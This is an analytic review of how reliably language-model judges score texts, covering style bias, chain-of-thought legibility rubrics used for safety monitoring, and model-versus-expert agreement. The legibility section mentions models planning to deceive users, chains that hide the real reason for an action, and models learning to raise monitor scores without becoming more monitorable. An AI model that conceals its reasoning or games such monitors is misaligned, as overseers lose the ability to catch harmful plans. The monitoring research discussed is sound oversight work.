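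Random variation between repeated ratings can account for an entire absolute difference. In Vasu and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratings differed by an average of 1.20 points between native-like and non-native-like papers, and by 1.23 between confident and hedged ones. Only the difference between confident and hedged papers had a consistent direction. When the same model reviewed the same paper repeatedly, its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.24. Two normally distributed ratings with that spread differ by an average of 2 × 1.24/√π, or 1.40 points, so noise alone could produce differences as large as both averages. Interpreting a style bias index, whether low or high, therefore requires comparing it with the variation in repeated scores for identical text.

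### The judge that gives every text the same score

A judge that gives every text 6 out of 10 has a style bias index of exactly zero, but it is useless because its scores don't separate good texts from bad ones.

OpenReviewer, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) trained on 79,000 expert reviews of machine-learning papers, came close to this. With the field background in SciStyleBench, its style bias index was 0.078, far below the 1.418 of Llama without this training. But its substance recognition and adversarial win rates were both zero. Ji and colleagues call this score collapse. Since ties count as losses, a judge that gives nearly every version the same score will get nearly zero on both.

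OpenReviewer can distinguish between papers when it reviews them in full. On 400 test papers, its ratings had a mean of 5.4 and a standard deviation of 1.1, both almost the same as for human reviewers' ratings. In SciStyleBench it received a short idea followed by a list of abstracts, which is very different from its training material. This difference could plausibly explain the collapse, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

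A milder form of the problem affects comparisons between ordinary judges. If one judge's scores are half as far apart as another's, its style bias index is half as large, even though both rank the texts in the same order. Dividing the index by the score gap between enriched and hollow versions would give a fairer comparison, unless that gap is zero.

Many judges use only a small part of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges often scored the better answer above 8 out of 10 and the worse one only slightly lower. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the better answer a strictly higher score 50.1% of the time. Ties count as failures in this measure, so a rate near 50% doesn't necessarily mean the model was guessing.

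Other tests of stability have the same weakness. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measure how often a judge's verdict stays the same when the wording of the instructions changes. A judge that gives the same wrong verdict for every wording gets a perfect score. They say this is intentional, because they treat accuracy as a separate question.

AI reviewers can also fail to lower their scores enough when a paper gets worse. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), researchers changed five numbers in each of 60 papers so that they contradicted the rest of the text. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one wrong number, but the scores barely fell. When the researchers removed the experiments and every table, Claude Opus lowered its score by about 6 points out of 100, Sonnet by about 2.5, and Haiku not at all.

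### Informing the judge about style

The simplest remedy that Ji and colleagues tried was to tell the judge to consider the influence of style before scoring. They also tried giving it a separate note about the style of each text, either from a strong general-purpose model or from a small model that they had trained for the task, SciStyleExtractor. These are the averages for the same four judges:

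| Method | Style bias index | Substance recognition | Adversarial wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Instruction to consider style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Note from a general-purpose model | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Note from the trained detector | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

The instruction helped only some judges. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's substance recognition from 0.46 to 0.73, but lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.62 to 0.55 and Qwen3.5-4B's from 0.80 to 0.75. One likely reason is that a general instruction doesn't specify which features are style or how much to adjust for them. Li and colleagues got a similar result with a strict prompt that warned against rewarding presentation. The prompt lowered ratings by 1.36 points on average but didn't consistently reduce the effect of the rewrites.

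More specific warnings can work better. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three newer judges on pairs of answers in which the wrong one had the more persuasive style. A warning about fake authority raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%, and Gemma 4's from 51.0% to 74.8%. Warnings about confident wording also helped the two judges that had room to improve. Warnings about length and formatting mostly made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy.

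SciStyleExtractor writes the judge a note that names the style, estimates how far the text departs from neutral prose, and lists what to disregard. For example, the note might label a text as verbose, say that the difference is stylistic and not substantive, and instruct the judge not to reward the elaboration. The detector is Qwen3.5-4B with a small trainable add-on, and the judge doesn't change.

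The training uses 2,000 pairs. For each text, a judge produces one set of scores with an ideal style note and another with the detector's note. Training then adjusts the detector to reduce

KL(P_ideal ‖ P_detector)

where P_ideal and P_detector are the probabilities of the judge's possible outputs with each note. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, so the detector learns to write notes that affect the judge as the ideal note would.

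The trained detector mainly helped judges recognize substance and did much less to reduce their sensitivity to style. The style bias index fell for Qwen3.5-4B and Llama, but rose from 0.28 to 0.51 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.37 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Those two judges may have started using more of the scale, which would produce fewer ties and larger score changes when the style changes.

The strong idea is always written plainly and the weak one persuasively, so a judge could reach a perfect adversarial win rate by penalising rhetoric without reading the science. This may be what happened when Qwen3.5-4B received notes from the general-purpose model. Its adversarial win rate reached 1.00, but its style bias index doubled to 1.28 and its substance recognition fell from 0.80 to 0.50. Ji and colleagues suspect overcorrection. Yin and colleagues' tests have the same limitation, because the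 persuasive style always accompanies the wrong answer. A balanced test would also include strong ideas in persuasive prose and weak ideas in plain prose.

The trained detector did better on all three measures, but its notes may give the judge part of the answer. If the notes can label a difference as stylistic or substantive, they give the judge information about the quality the benchmark tests. The gain in substance recognition could then come partly from the detector recognising DeepSeek-V3's hollow and flawed rewrites.

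The detector also might not work on styles outside its training. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier detector trained to spot four biases, including preferences for length and for a cheerful tone. When Yin and colleagues tried that detector on three new biases with three judges, it reduced accuracy in five of the nine cases. Asking the judge to review its own verdict for the named bias improved accuracy in all nine.

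### Which ideas reach the top

Ji and colleagues also ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared the top of each ranking with the top of the ranking for the plain versions. The share of ideas that changed was 4.6% for the top 5 and 15.9% for the top 30. If these figures are the share of each list that was replaced, changing the style replaces about one idea for every four or five top-5 lists, and about five ideas in each top-30 list.

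Some of this turnover would happen even if the style stayed the same. Judges often give many ideas the same score, so a tiny difference, or even the rule for breaking ties, can determine which idea ranks 30th and which ranks 31st. Scoring the plain versions twice would show how much of the turnover is due to chance.

The trained detector didn't make the rankings more stable. The average shift in rank was 2.1 places with direct judging and 2.8 with the detector. A shift is desirable when the substance has changed, and the hollow, flawed and enriched versions moved 2.9 places, compared with 1.9 for the purely rhetorical ones. But changing only the rhetoric still moved an idea about two thirds as far as changing the science.

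## Legibility scores for chains of thought

A chain of thought can show what a model is planning before it acts. If a model plans to trick a user into handing over control of a computer, a person or another model monitoring the chain can raise the alarm. This works only if the monitor can read the chain, and models don't always reason in ordinary language. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, mention that a recent OpenAI report on misaligned agents included plain-language interpretations next to the agents' chains of thought, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

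Developers score legibility to check whether new training methods or designs are making chains of thought harder to read. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chains were substantially less useful for monitoring than those of its earlier models. Google DeepMind has said that Gemini 4 Argon is also harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its chains are still legible. Legibility is therefore only one requirement for monitoring, because even a perfectly readable chain can leave out the real reason for an action.

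Davies and Bearman want leading developers to publish an average legibility score from 0 to 4 for several types of task, scored by a model judge calibrated against human ratings. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish some evidence on legibility but define it differently. Only Google DeepMind reports it in the form Davies and Bearman recommend.

### Google DeepMind's two scores

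That form comes from Emmons and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and published their judge's full prompt in October 2025. The judge scores legibility and coverage separately:

| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Everything is understandable | All the reasoning needed for the answer |
| 3 | Mostly understandable, with a few difficult phrases | Most of the necessary steps |
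| 2 | Some parts make sense and others don't | Some steps, but several important ones missing |
| 1 | Mostly unintelligible | Only a few relevant ideas |
| 0 | Unintelligible, or in a different language from the question | None of the necessary steps |

The prompt includes examples about a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A chain that names the Pythagorean theorem and works through to 5 gets full marks for legibility and coverage. When the question is in English, the same reasoning in German gets 4 for coverage but 0 for legibility, because legibility is scored for the person who asked. A chain that contains only a statement of the need to compute √25 gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage. A dreamlike chain, in which the numbers appear as clouds, gets 2 for both.

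For the top legibility score, the paper requires a chain to be "easy to follow", while the prompt requires only that a typical person can follow it. The disordered train solution would get a 4 under the prompt's wording but might lose a point under the paper's. The prompt's wording therefore fits legibility, while the paper's is closer to readability.

Emmons and colleagues use only difficult tasks, because on an easy one the model may not need its chain and may write it as an afterthought. They also score only chains that end in the correct answer. A model's reasoning is sometimes confused on hard questions, so including its failures would mix legibility with ability. Excluding them is reasonable for monitoring, but it makes the score less useful for grading reasoning in general, because a reader most needs to find mistakes in the excluded chains. It also complicates comparisons between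 models, because each is scored only on the questions it got right, and a weaker model may have answered mostly the easier ones correctly.

### Tests with deliberately spoiled text

To check the judge, Emmons and colleagues first wrote several versions of one chain of thought about balancing a chemical equation. They made the language increasingly flowery or nonsensical, up to random characters, or removed more and more of the derivation. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, eventually gave every version the score they expected. But they had used these same versions to improve its prompt, so the agreement isn't independent evidence that the judge works.

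They then automatically degraded a larger set of real chains of thought. To reduce legibility, they encoded the text, translated it into a fictional language, swapped words for unrelated ones, or changed language every few words. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. Removing paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage, often without affecting the legibility of the remaining text.

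These tests show that the judge can detect gibberish, but like the tests with altered steps, they measure only whether it notices damage. A judge that gave 4 to every chain in normal English and 1 to everything else would do well on the automatic tests, even though it could not tell a clear explanation from a tedious one. Testing whether a judge can rank ordinary prose would require matched rewrites of readable chains and a human baseline.

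### Scores close to the maximum

Emmons and colleagues then scored five models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions. They repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, to check whether Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own chains. These are the average scores as percentages of the maximum:

| Model that wrote the chains | Legibility, judged by Pro | Legibility, judged by Flash | Coverage, judged by Pro |
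|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 99.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 93.6 | 95.3 |

With scores this high, a few deductions determine the ranking. A chain that scores 3 instead of 4 loses 25 percentage points, so Qwen3's average of 97.3% means that at most 11% of its chains got less than full marks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, fewer than 1% did. Most of the chains got the same score, even if some were much harder to read than others.

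Emmons and colleagues describe the two judges' results as similar, and both judges rank the five models in the same order. But the largest possible share of imperfect Qwen3 chains rises from 11% to 26% when Flash is the judge. Both judges are Gemini models and rank the two Gemini models highest, so a judge from another company would have been a better test of favouritism.

The deductions were partly about style. No chain scored below 2, and the flaws the judge listed in the lowest-scoring chains included repetition, circularity and a convoluted structure. Deducting points for these may be fair if they would make a reader lose track of the reasoning, but the prompt doesn't require a chain to be concise.

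Newer work uses the same rubrics with a newer judge. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS 120B to write shorter chains and had GPT-5.6-Luna score the results. They combined the two scores as

M = √(legibility × coverage)

M fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on difficult science questions after 200 training steps, and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics. So the scores can show a decline even when they start near the maximum.

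The combined score, M, doesn't show whether legibility or coverage declined. A chain that scores 4 for legibility and 3 for coverage has the same M, 3.46, as one that scores 3 for legibility and 4 for coverage. Anwar and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to missing reasoning, which is plausible when the training rewards short chains.

They then trained the model to write chains that say more about its eventual output, which recovered 56% of the loss on the science questions. This second round didn't use the judge's scores, so the model had no direct incentive to write whatever the judge liked. That follows the advice of Emmons and colleagues, who warn against training on the scores because a model could learn to raise them without becoming easier to monitor. Anwar and colleagues also report the lowest score among four chains for each question, which is useful when the average leaves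 so little room for differences.

### The dispute over DeepSeek-R1

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) seems to contradict DeepSeek-R1's legibility score of 99%. Jose had GPT-4o score chains for illegibility, so higher scores are worse. R1 averaged 4.30, and according to the paper 29.4% of its chains scored at least 7.

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that the illegible chains came from how some companies host R1 rather than from the model itself. Anyone can download R1, and some of the many companies that host it configure it badly. A bad configuration can make the model produce a jumble of unrelated words, which is what the examples in Jose's paper looked like. Jose replied that the hosts with legible chains were the ones offering a compressed version of R1, which would suggest that the legible chains came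 from an altered model.

To settle the question, nostalgebraist reran the experiment with Jose's code and the same grader, GPT-4o. Both runs used 100 graduate-level science questions, with the answer options removed, and three chains per question. The main difference was the hosting company, which was Targon in the original run and Novita in the new one. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts used the same degree of compression.

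| | Targon, original run | Novita, rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Chains that scored at least 7 | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The 20.3% is nostalgebraist's calculation from data Jose shared. It is unclear why it differs from the 29.4% in the paper, but both figures are far above zero.

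The accuracy figures suggest that Targon had the faulty setup. If R1 normally solved hard problems through illegible reasoning, Novita, whose chains were readable, should have done worse, but it did better. On the questions with the most illegible chains in the original run, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. This probably exaggerates the gap, because choosing the questions on which Targon did worst also selects for bad luck. The overall gap of nearly 12 points is a fairer measure. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nobody could compare either host with the official version.

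Jose found the rerun convincing, accepted that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions, and said that testing each host's accuracy would have been better than relying on its label. But Jose didn't think the accuracy figures showed that illegible reasoning is useless, since a model could get some benefit from it and still do better with readable reasoning. The rerun didn't test this possibility, as nostalgebraist agreed.

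### A faulty host and a faulty grader

Jose also reported feedback that GPT-4o had given inflated illegibility scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. Jose thought this was less serious than the hosting problem.

The two faults need different fixes. Targon's server apparently produced real gibberish, and GPT-4o was right to call it illegible. The mistake was attributing the gibberish to R1. A better grader would have given the same text an equally bad score. The fix was to change the host, which lowered the average score by about two points with the same grader.

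Changing the host could not correct the grader's own errors. In the rerun, nostalgebraist saw no chain that was illegible in any meaningful sense, yet GPT-4o gave three chains a 5. It commented that the chemical notation in one chain might confuse readers who didn't know it, and that the explanation was verbose and somewhat repetitive. The notation was SMILES, which writes a molecule's structure as a line of text, and someone who asks a graduate-level question about it can presumably read it. Repetition makes a chain tedious, but it doesn't stop a reader from following it. If the criterion is legibility, these deductions look like stylistic bias.

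The size of the bias is unknown because, apart from nostalgebraist's quick look, no person scored the Novita chains. The average of 2.28 could be about right, or the scores could all be too high. Other graders might give different results. In *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (April 2026), Bernick described how hard it is to reproduce illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using model judges to detect it. Bernick found that scores were not very consistent between graders, and suspected that graders react to Chinese words even when the words make sense in context.

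Whether a deduction for Chinese words is an error depends on the rubric. Google DeepMind instructs its judge to deduct points for any switch of language, because the person who asked the question may not be able to read the other language. For a grader looking for meaningless text, the same deduction would be wrong. Legibility scores from different rubrics are therefore hard to compare, even if the judges follow their instructions perfectly.

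Bernick also found signs that the scores partly reflect length. When the reasoning model QwQ received complete chains and answered from them, it was correct more often with chains that had worse legibility scores. This effect disappeared after controlling for length, which suggests that longer chains both helped the model more and were more likely to get a bad score.

### What people thought of R1's chains

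Human readers have also found R1's chains hard going. For Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, 100 people rated reasoning on questions about which events overlapped in time. Each person saw five examples of one of four kinds:

- R1's original chains
- summaries of those chains, in under 100 words
- explanations written afterwards by GPT-4o-mini
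- short, correct chains assembled by a program from the relevant facts

| Statement or question, rated from 1 to 5 | R1's chains | Summaries | Explanations | Program's chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

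R1's chains had the worst ratings on every measure. The paper calls the figures medians, but they are probably means, because the median of 25 people's average ratings over five examples would have to be a multiple of 0.2.

A rating of 3.46 out of 5 doesn't directly contradict a legibility score of 99%. Google DeepMind's judge scores whether a person can follow a chain at all, and its rubric doesn't penalise long or winding reasoning, while the participants rated how easily they followed it. Someone can understand all of a long chain and still find it exhausting to read. On average, the participants agreed slightly that they could follow R1's steps, whereas people would disagree if the steps were unintelligible.

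Emmons and colleagues also used problems hard enough to need a long chain, while the questions about time usually depended on one or two facts in a short passage. A page of deliberation about such a question is annoying because most of it is unnecessary. The study also can't separate the effect of length from that of other qualities, because the alternatives were much shorter than the originals or had a simpler structure.

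Neither study provides a set of chains that both people and a judge scored with the same rubric. Davies and Bearman's proposal for a calibrated judge would require such a set. Without one, legibility scores have no human baseline, and a drop from 99% to 97% could reflect a real loss for readers, a quirk of the judge, or both.

### Testing a chain on weaker models

Bhambri and colleagues also used the four kinds of chains to train smaller models. R1's chains, which people liked least, gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models.

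Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, turned this kind of usefulness into a measure that doesn't need a judge's opinion. They give a weak model the first 2% of a strong model's chain and let it continue to an answer, then the first 4%, and so on up to the whole chain. If the weak model starts to get the right answer, the chain has given it something it could use. Slightly simplified, their main measure of transfer utility is

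U = (1/50) × [a(2) + a(4) + … + a(100)]

where a(x) is the weak models' accuracy after they have seen the first x% of the chains. If they are right 20% of the time throughout the first half of the chains and 80% of the time throughout the second half, U is 50%.

A chain that gives the answer in its first sentence would get a very high U without explaining anything. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also measure how evenly the help is spread:

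E = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log 50

Here h(x) is the share of chains for which the weak model first succeeds at x%, excluding chains where it never succeeds. E is 0 if the first success always comes at the same point and 1 if it is equally likely at each of the fifty points. A further check used only the part of each chain before the correct answer first appeared, and the ranking of models by U stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.84.

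The study covers 84,396 chains from twelve open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. Transfer utility uses only problems that all twelve strong models had solved, which avoids the problem of scoring each model on a different set of questions. These are some of the rankings, where 1 is best and the shortest chains rank first for length:

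| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility (U) | Rank for evenness (E) | Rank for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 81% | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models have some of the least useful chains. This is true of GPT-OSS 120B, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are tied for third in accuracy and have two of the most useful chains. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, with a margin of error of 0.03. That margin can't reflect the uncertainty from having just twelve models, and that uncertainty would make even a correlation of zero plausible. Using the models' overall ranks gives a correlation of about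 −0.17.

The link with length is stronger, at 0.68. This may be partly because the measure uses percentages. OpenReasoning-32B's chains average 5,716 tokens (words or parts of words) and Gemma-3-12B's average 686, so the first tenth gives the weak model about 570 tokens from one and 70 from the other. But length isn't the whole explanation, because the ranking after adjustment for length still correlates with the original at 0.73.

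Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether useful chains are easier to check. Weak models classified whole chains as correct or incorrect. In mathematics, the chains Phi-3-Mini flagged as wrong were more often actually wrong when they came from models with high transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. On the science questions, no positive relationship remained after adjustment for length. A plausible reason is that a weak model can recheck arithmetic but can't verify a scientific fact it hasn't learned.

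Reward models, which developers use to score outputs during training, gave scores that were almost unrelated to how much a chain helped weaker models. On 1,761 problems that all twelve models had solved, the correlation between reward and transfer utility for individual chains was between −0.09 and 0.02. Training with such a reward would therefore do little to encourage chains that help weaker models. However, these reward models weren't designed to measure legibility, so the result doesn't show how well a judge with a legibility rubric would do.

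Only DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B appear in both this study and that of Emmons and colleagues. GPT-OSS has a slightly higher legibility score, while R1 has higher coverage and much higher transfer utility. This would be expected if transfer utility depends more on which steps are present than on how readable they are, but two models are too few to test that. There were also no human readers, and what helps a one-billion-parameter model may not help a person.

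### Can a judge tell which steps mattered?

Even when every sentence is readable, it may be unclear which ones led to the answer. In September 2026, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared the steps that judges considered important with the steps that changed the outcome. They defined the importance of a step as

importance = P(final answer | chain including the step) − P(final answer | chain before the step)

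where P is the probability that the model will end with the answer it originally gave. To estimate it, they stopped a chain at each step, had the model continue 50 times, and counted how often it reached that answer.

In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look similar, but only the second changed the probability of the final answer, raising it from about 52% to 94%.

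Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps qualified in chains that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its long reasoning mode turned off. Four judges, the best of which was Qwen3.6-27B, then read the chains and rated each step's importance.

Du and colleagues measured success by average precision, which is high when a judge ranks the consequential steps highest. Random ratings would score about 0.02. Even a perfect judge would score below 1 because the estimates of importance contain random error, so they compared different halves of their data to find a realistic maximum. The best judge did better than chance but scored only one-ninth to one-sixth of that maximum, depending on the test set.

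Training helped, but unevenly. Models trained to predict each step's importance scored 0.28 to 0.30 on chains with wrong answers, about half the realistic maximum. On chains with correct answers they scored 0.07 to 0.10, against a maximum of 0.51 to 0.64. One possible reason is that the important step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to recognise. Larger trained models did little better than small ones, so the text may not contain enough information to identify the steps that mattered.

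The judges were much weaker than the best current models, and no person attempted the task. The definition of importance is also unusual, because a logically essential step can have no importance under it. In the train problem, a model that never gets the conversion wrong will reach 80 km/h whether or not it writes that 45 minutes is three quarters of an hour, so the step doesn't change the probability of that answer. A judge that chose the conversion as the key step would have understood the reasoning but still lost marks.

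## Model judges compared with expert readers

Experts are well placed to check a model's judgments of specialised reasoning, because they can tell whether an analysis is useful as well as whether it reads well. But experts often disagree, and when they do, no model can agree with all of them.

### Insight or common knowledge?

*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* (2026) compared two ways of having a language model analyse 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. The baseline used a single prompt. The structured procedure had prompts for particular tasks, such as uncovering assumptions, noticing what was absent and challenging the conclusions. Judges from three model families scored the structured analyses higher:

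| Judge | Lead of the structured analyses, by field |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% to 32.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% to 25.3% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6% to 26.9% |

Four experts judged the analyses without knowing which procedure had produced each one. Two preferred the baseline because it was more concrete and more careful with facts. One preferred the structured analyses for their deeper inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

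According to the paper, model judges and experts disagree because judges reward an analysis for stating what is implicit, while experts want to learn something new. The judges scored the structured analyses highest on surfacing assumptions, but the experts who preferred the baseline found those assumptions obvious. For example, a judge might credit an analysis for noticing that a surgical study assumes patients do their exercises, which every hand surgeon knows.

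Four experts are enough to show that some specialists don't share the judges' preference, but too few to show what specialists usually prefer. Of the three who had a preference, one chose the structured analyses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the share of experts with a preference who would choose them. At least one of the three fields had no more than one expert, so a difference between fields could just be a difference between people.

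The explanation depends on comments from two experts, who also praised the baseline's handling of facts. The judges may therefore have missed careless claims rather than overvalued obvious ones. If experts marked each statement as new, known or wrong, researchers could compare those marks with the judges' scores.

Judges from two of the families also chose the structured analysis in 96.2% of comparisons when they had no scoring criteria. The paper concludes that the bias is intrinsic to the judges. The result suggests that the rubric didn't create the preference, but the preference may not be a bias, because the two analyses differ in content. The structured one spells out the assumptions, which might help a newcomer to hand surgery.

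*LitReview Arena* (2026) found a starker disagreement over literature reviews. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but a Qwen judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall utility, compared with 2490 for GPT-5.2's drafts. With that gap, a human draft would almost never win. The paper suggests that the judge may have rewarded model-like fluency rather than quality. This is plausible, although the drafts also differed in content.

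### Judges who agree and readers who don't

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students rated 60 of the analyses against the court's own reasoning. The students were trained in the court's case law and supervised by an expert, but they weren't independent experts. Three model judges, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, followed the same instructions as the students.

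The raters scored how comprehensively each analysis covered four legal steps, such as deciding whether a restriction on speech was necessary in a democratic society. They also scored each analysis as a whole for conciseness.

| | Comprehensiveness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the students (α) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Students within one point of each other | 87% | 91% |
| Agreement among the judges (α) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
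| Each judge's correlation with the students' average (ρ) | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.28 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance:

α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

D_observed is how much the raters differ on the same text, and D_expected is how much they would differ if someone shuffled their scores among the texts. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Spearman's ρ compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

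Raina and colleagues attribute the students' low α to scores clustering near the top of the scale, and point out that the students were usually within one point of each other. But two raters who each tossed a coin to choose between 4 and 5 would always be within one point, with an α of about zero. The students may well have agreed that most of the analyses were good, but their scores are weak evidence of which ones were better.

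This limits how well any judge can do. The average of three students' scores contains random variation that a judge can't predict, even if it knows exactly how good each analysis is. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, estimates this limit in two steps. The Spearman–Brown formula first gives the reliability of an average over k raters:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

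where r is the reliability of a single rater. The highest correlation to expect from a perfect judge is then √R. With three students and r = 0.09, R is 0.27/1.18 = 0.23, and the ceiling is about 0.48. This is only a rough figure, because α isn't exactly the r in the formula and Raina and colleagues may have averaged the four steps before they calculated the correlations.

GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is about 70% of the estimated maximum, and Claude's 0.16 is about a third, so the judges appear to agree with the students more than the raw figures suggest. The difference between the judges is uncertain because a correlation based on 60 analyses has a margin of error of about 0.25.

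Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges share a pattern of their own and are reliable but not valid. Agreement is weak evidence that the judges are right, since three judges that all rewarded tidy headings would agree with each other. But comprehensiveness was the only criterion on which the judges agreed with each other more than the students did. On conciseness, DeepSeek was consistently lenient and Claude strict. A constant difference like this lowers α even when two judges rank the texts in the same order.

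The judges did better at comparing averages. GPT-5.4 had written its analyses with three prompts, and the students and the judges ranked the prompts in the same order for comprehensiveness. The best prompt led the worst by 0.50 points in the students' scores and 0.52 in the judges'.

More raters raise the ceiling on a judge's correlation with their average score, even if the raters agree no better with each other. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the average correlation between two of the 16 experts was only 0.158, but the ceiling is about 0.87. A judge reached 0.715. The paper compares this with the 0.158, which is unfair because averaging removes much of the experts' random variation. By the same formulas that give the ceiling, one expert's scores should correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, which is still much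 lower than the judge's correlation.

### Lawyers with a list of issues

Lawyers can agree closely when they answer precise questions. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) turns Korean court judgments into structured lists of issues. A life-insurance dispute might depend on whether the death was an accident, and that might depend on whether its cause was external. For each issue, a grader decides whether a model's analysis raised it and whether it reached the court's conclusion.

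Two groups of licensed lawyers graded analyses of 44 cases in this way, and their scores agreed with an α of 0.87. GPT and Gemini judges agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74. Even with detailed rubrics, smaller open models were less reliable. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reached 0.53, and the 4-billion-parameter version reached 0.20.

This is good evidence that strong model judges can follow an expert rubric, even older ones such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the rubric alone doesn't explain the contrast with the human-rights study. Twelve models of very different ability wrote the Korean analyses, while GPT-5.4 wrote all the human-rights ones. Raters agree on a ranking more easily when some texts are much worse than others. Half of the full score also depends on whether the analysis predicted the court's final order. That is easy to check, so it will have raised the α values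 if they cover the full score.

Lee and colleagues also had the model judges give each analysis a single score from 0 to 10, with the whole court judgment as a reference. The models agreed with each other less when they used this scale than when they used the lists of issues. Lawyers didn't use the single scale, so the experiment can't show how much the lists improved the models' agreement with lawyers.

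The model judges were more lenient than the lawyers and tended to accept legal concepts that only resembled the right one. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found the same tendency in a Polish legal exam. GPT-4o scored the answers more generously than the examining committee, and its comments focused on surface features and missed many of the legal weaknesses the committee had found.

Issue lists leave less room for stylistic bias because the model judge looks for particular content. However, the issues have to come from a court judgment, which a new case doesn't have. More subjective criteria seem to be harder for model judges. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five model judges and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. For task quality, the correlation between the models and people was 88% as high as the correlation among people. For two more subjective criteria,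 it was 58% and 66% as high.

### A small average gap

Prophet Arena is a benchmark in which language models forecast real events. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the reasoning behind the forecasts from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including the use of sources and the treatment of uncertainty. People then graded 170 examples with the same rubric, without knowing which model had written the reasoning or how Claude had scored it. The human scores differed from Claude's by 0.42 points on average, and over 94% were within one point.

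The judge clearly used the scale much as people did, but a small average gap between their scores doesn't show that it ranked the examples as they did. Suppose people give 58 of 100 examples a 4 and the other 42 either a 3 or a 5. A judge that gives every example a 4 will have an average gap of 0.42 and will always be within one point, even though it can't tell any two examples apart. Yang and colleagues don't report a rank correlation, which would have revealed such a problem.

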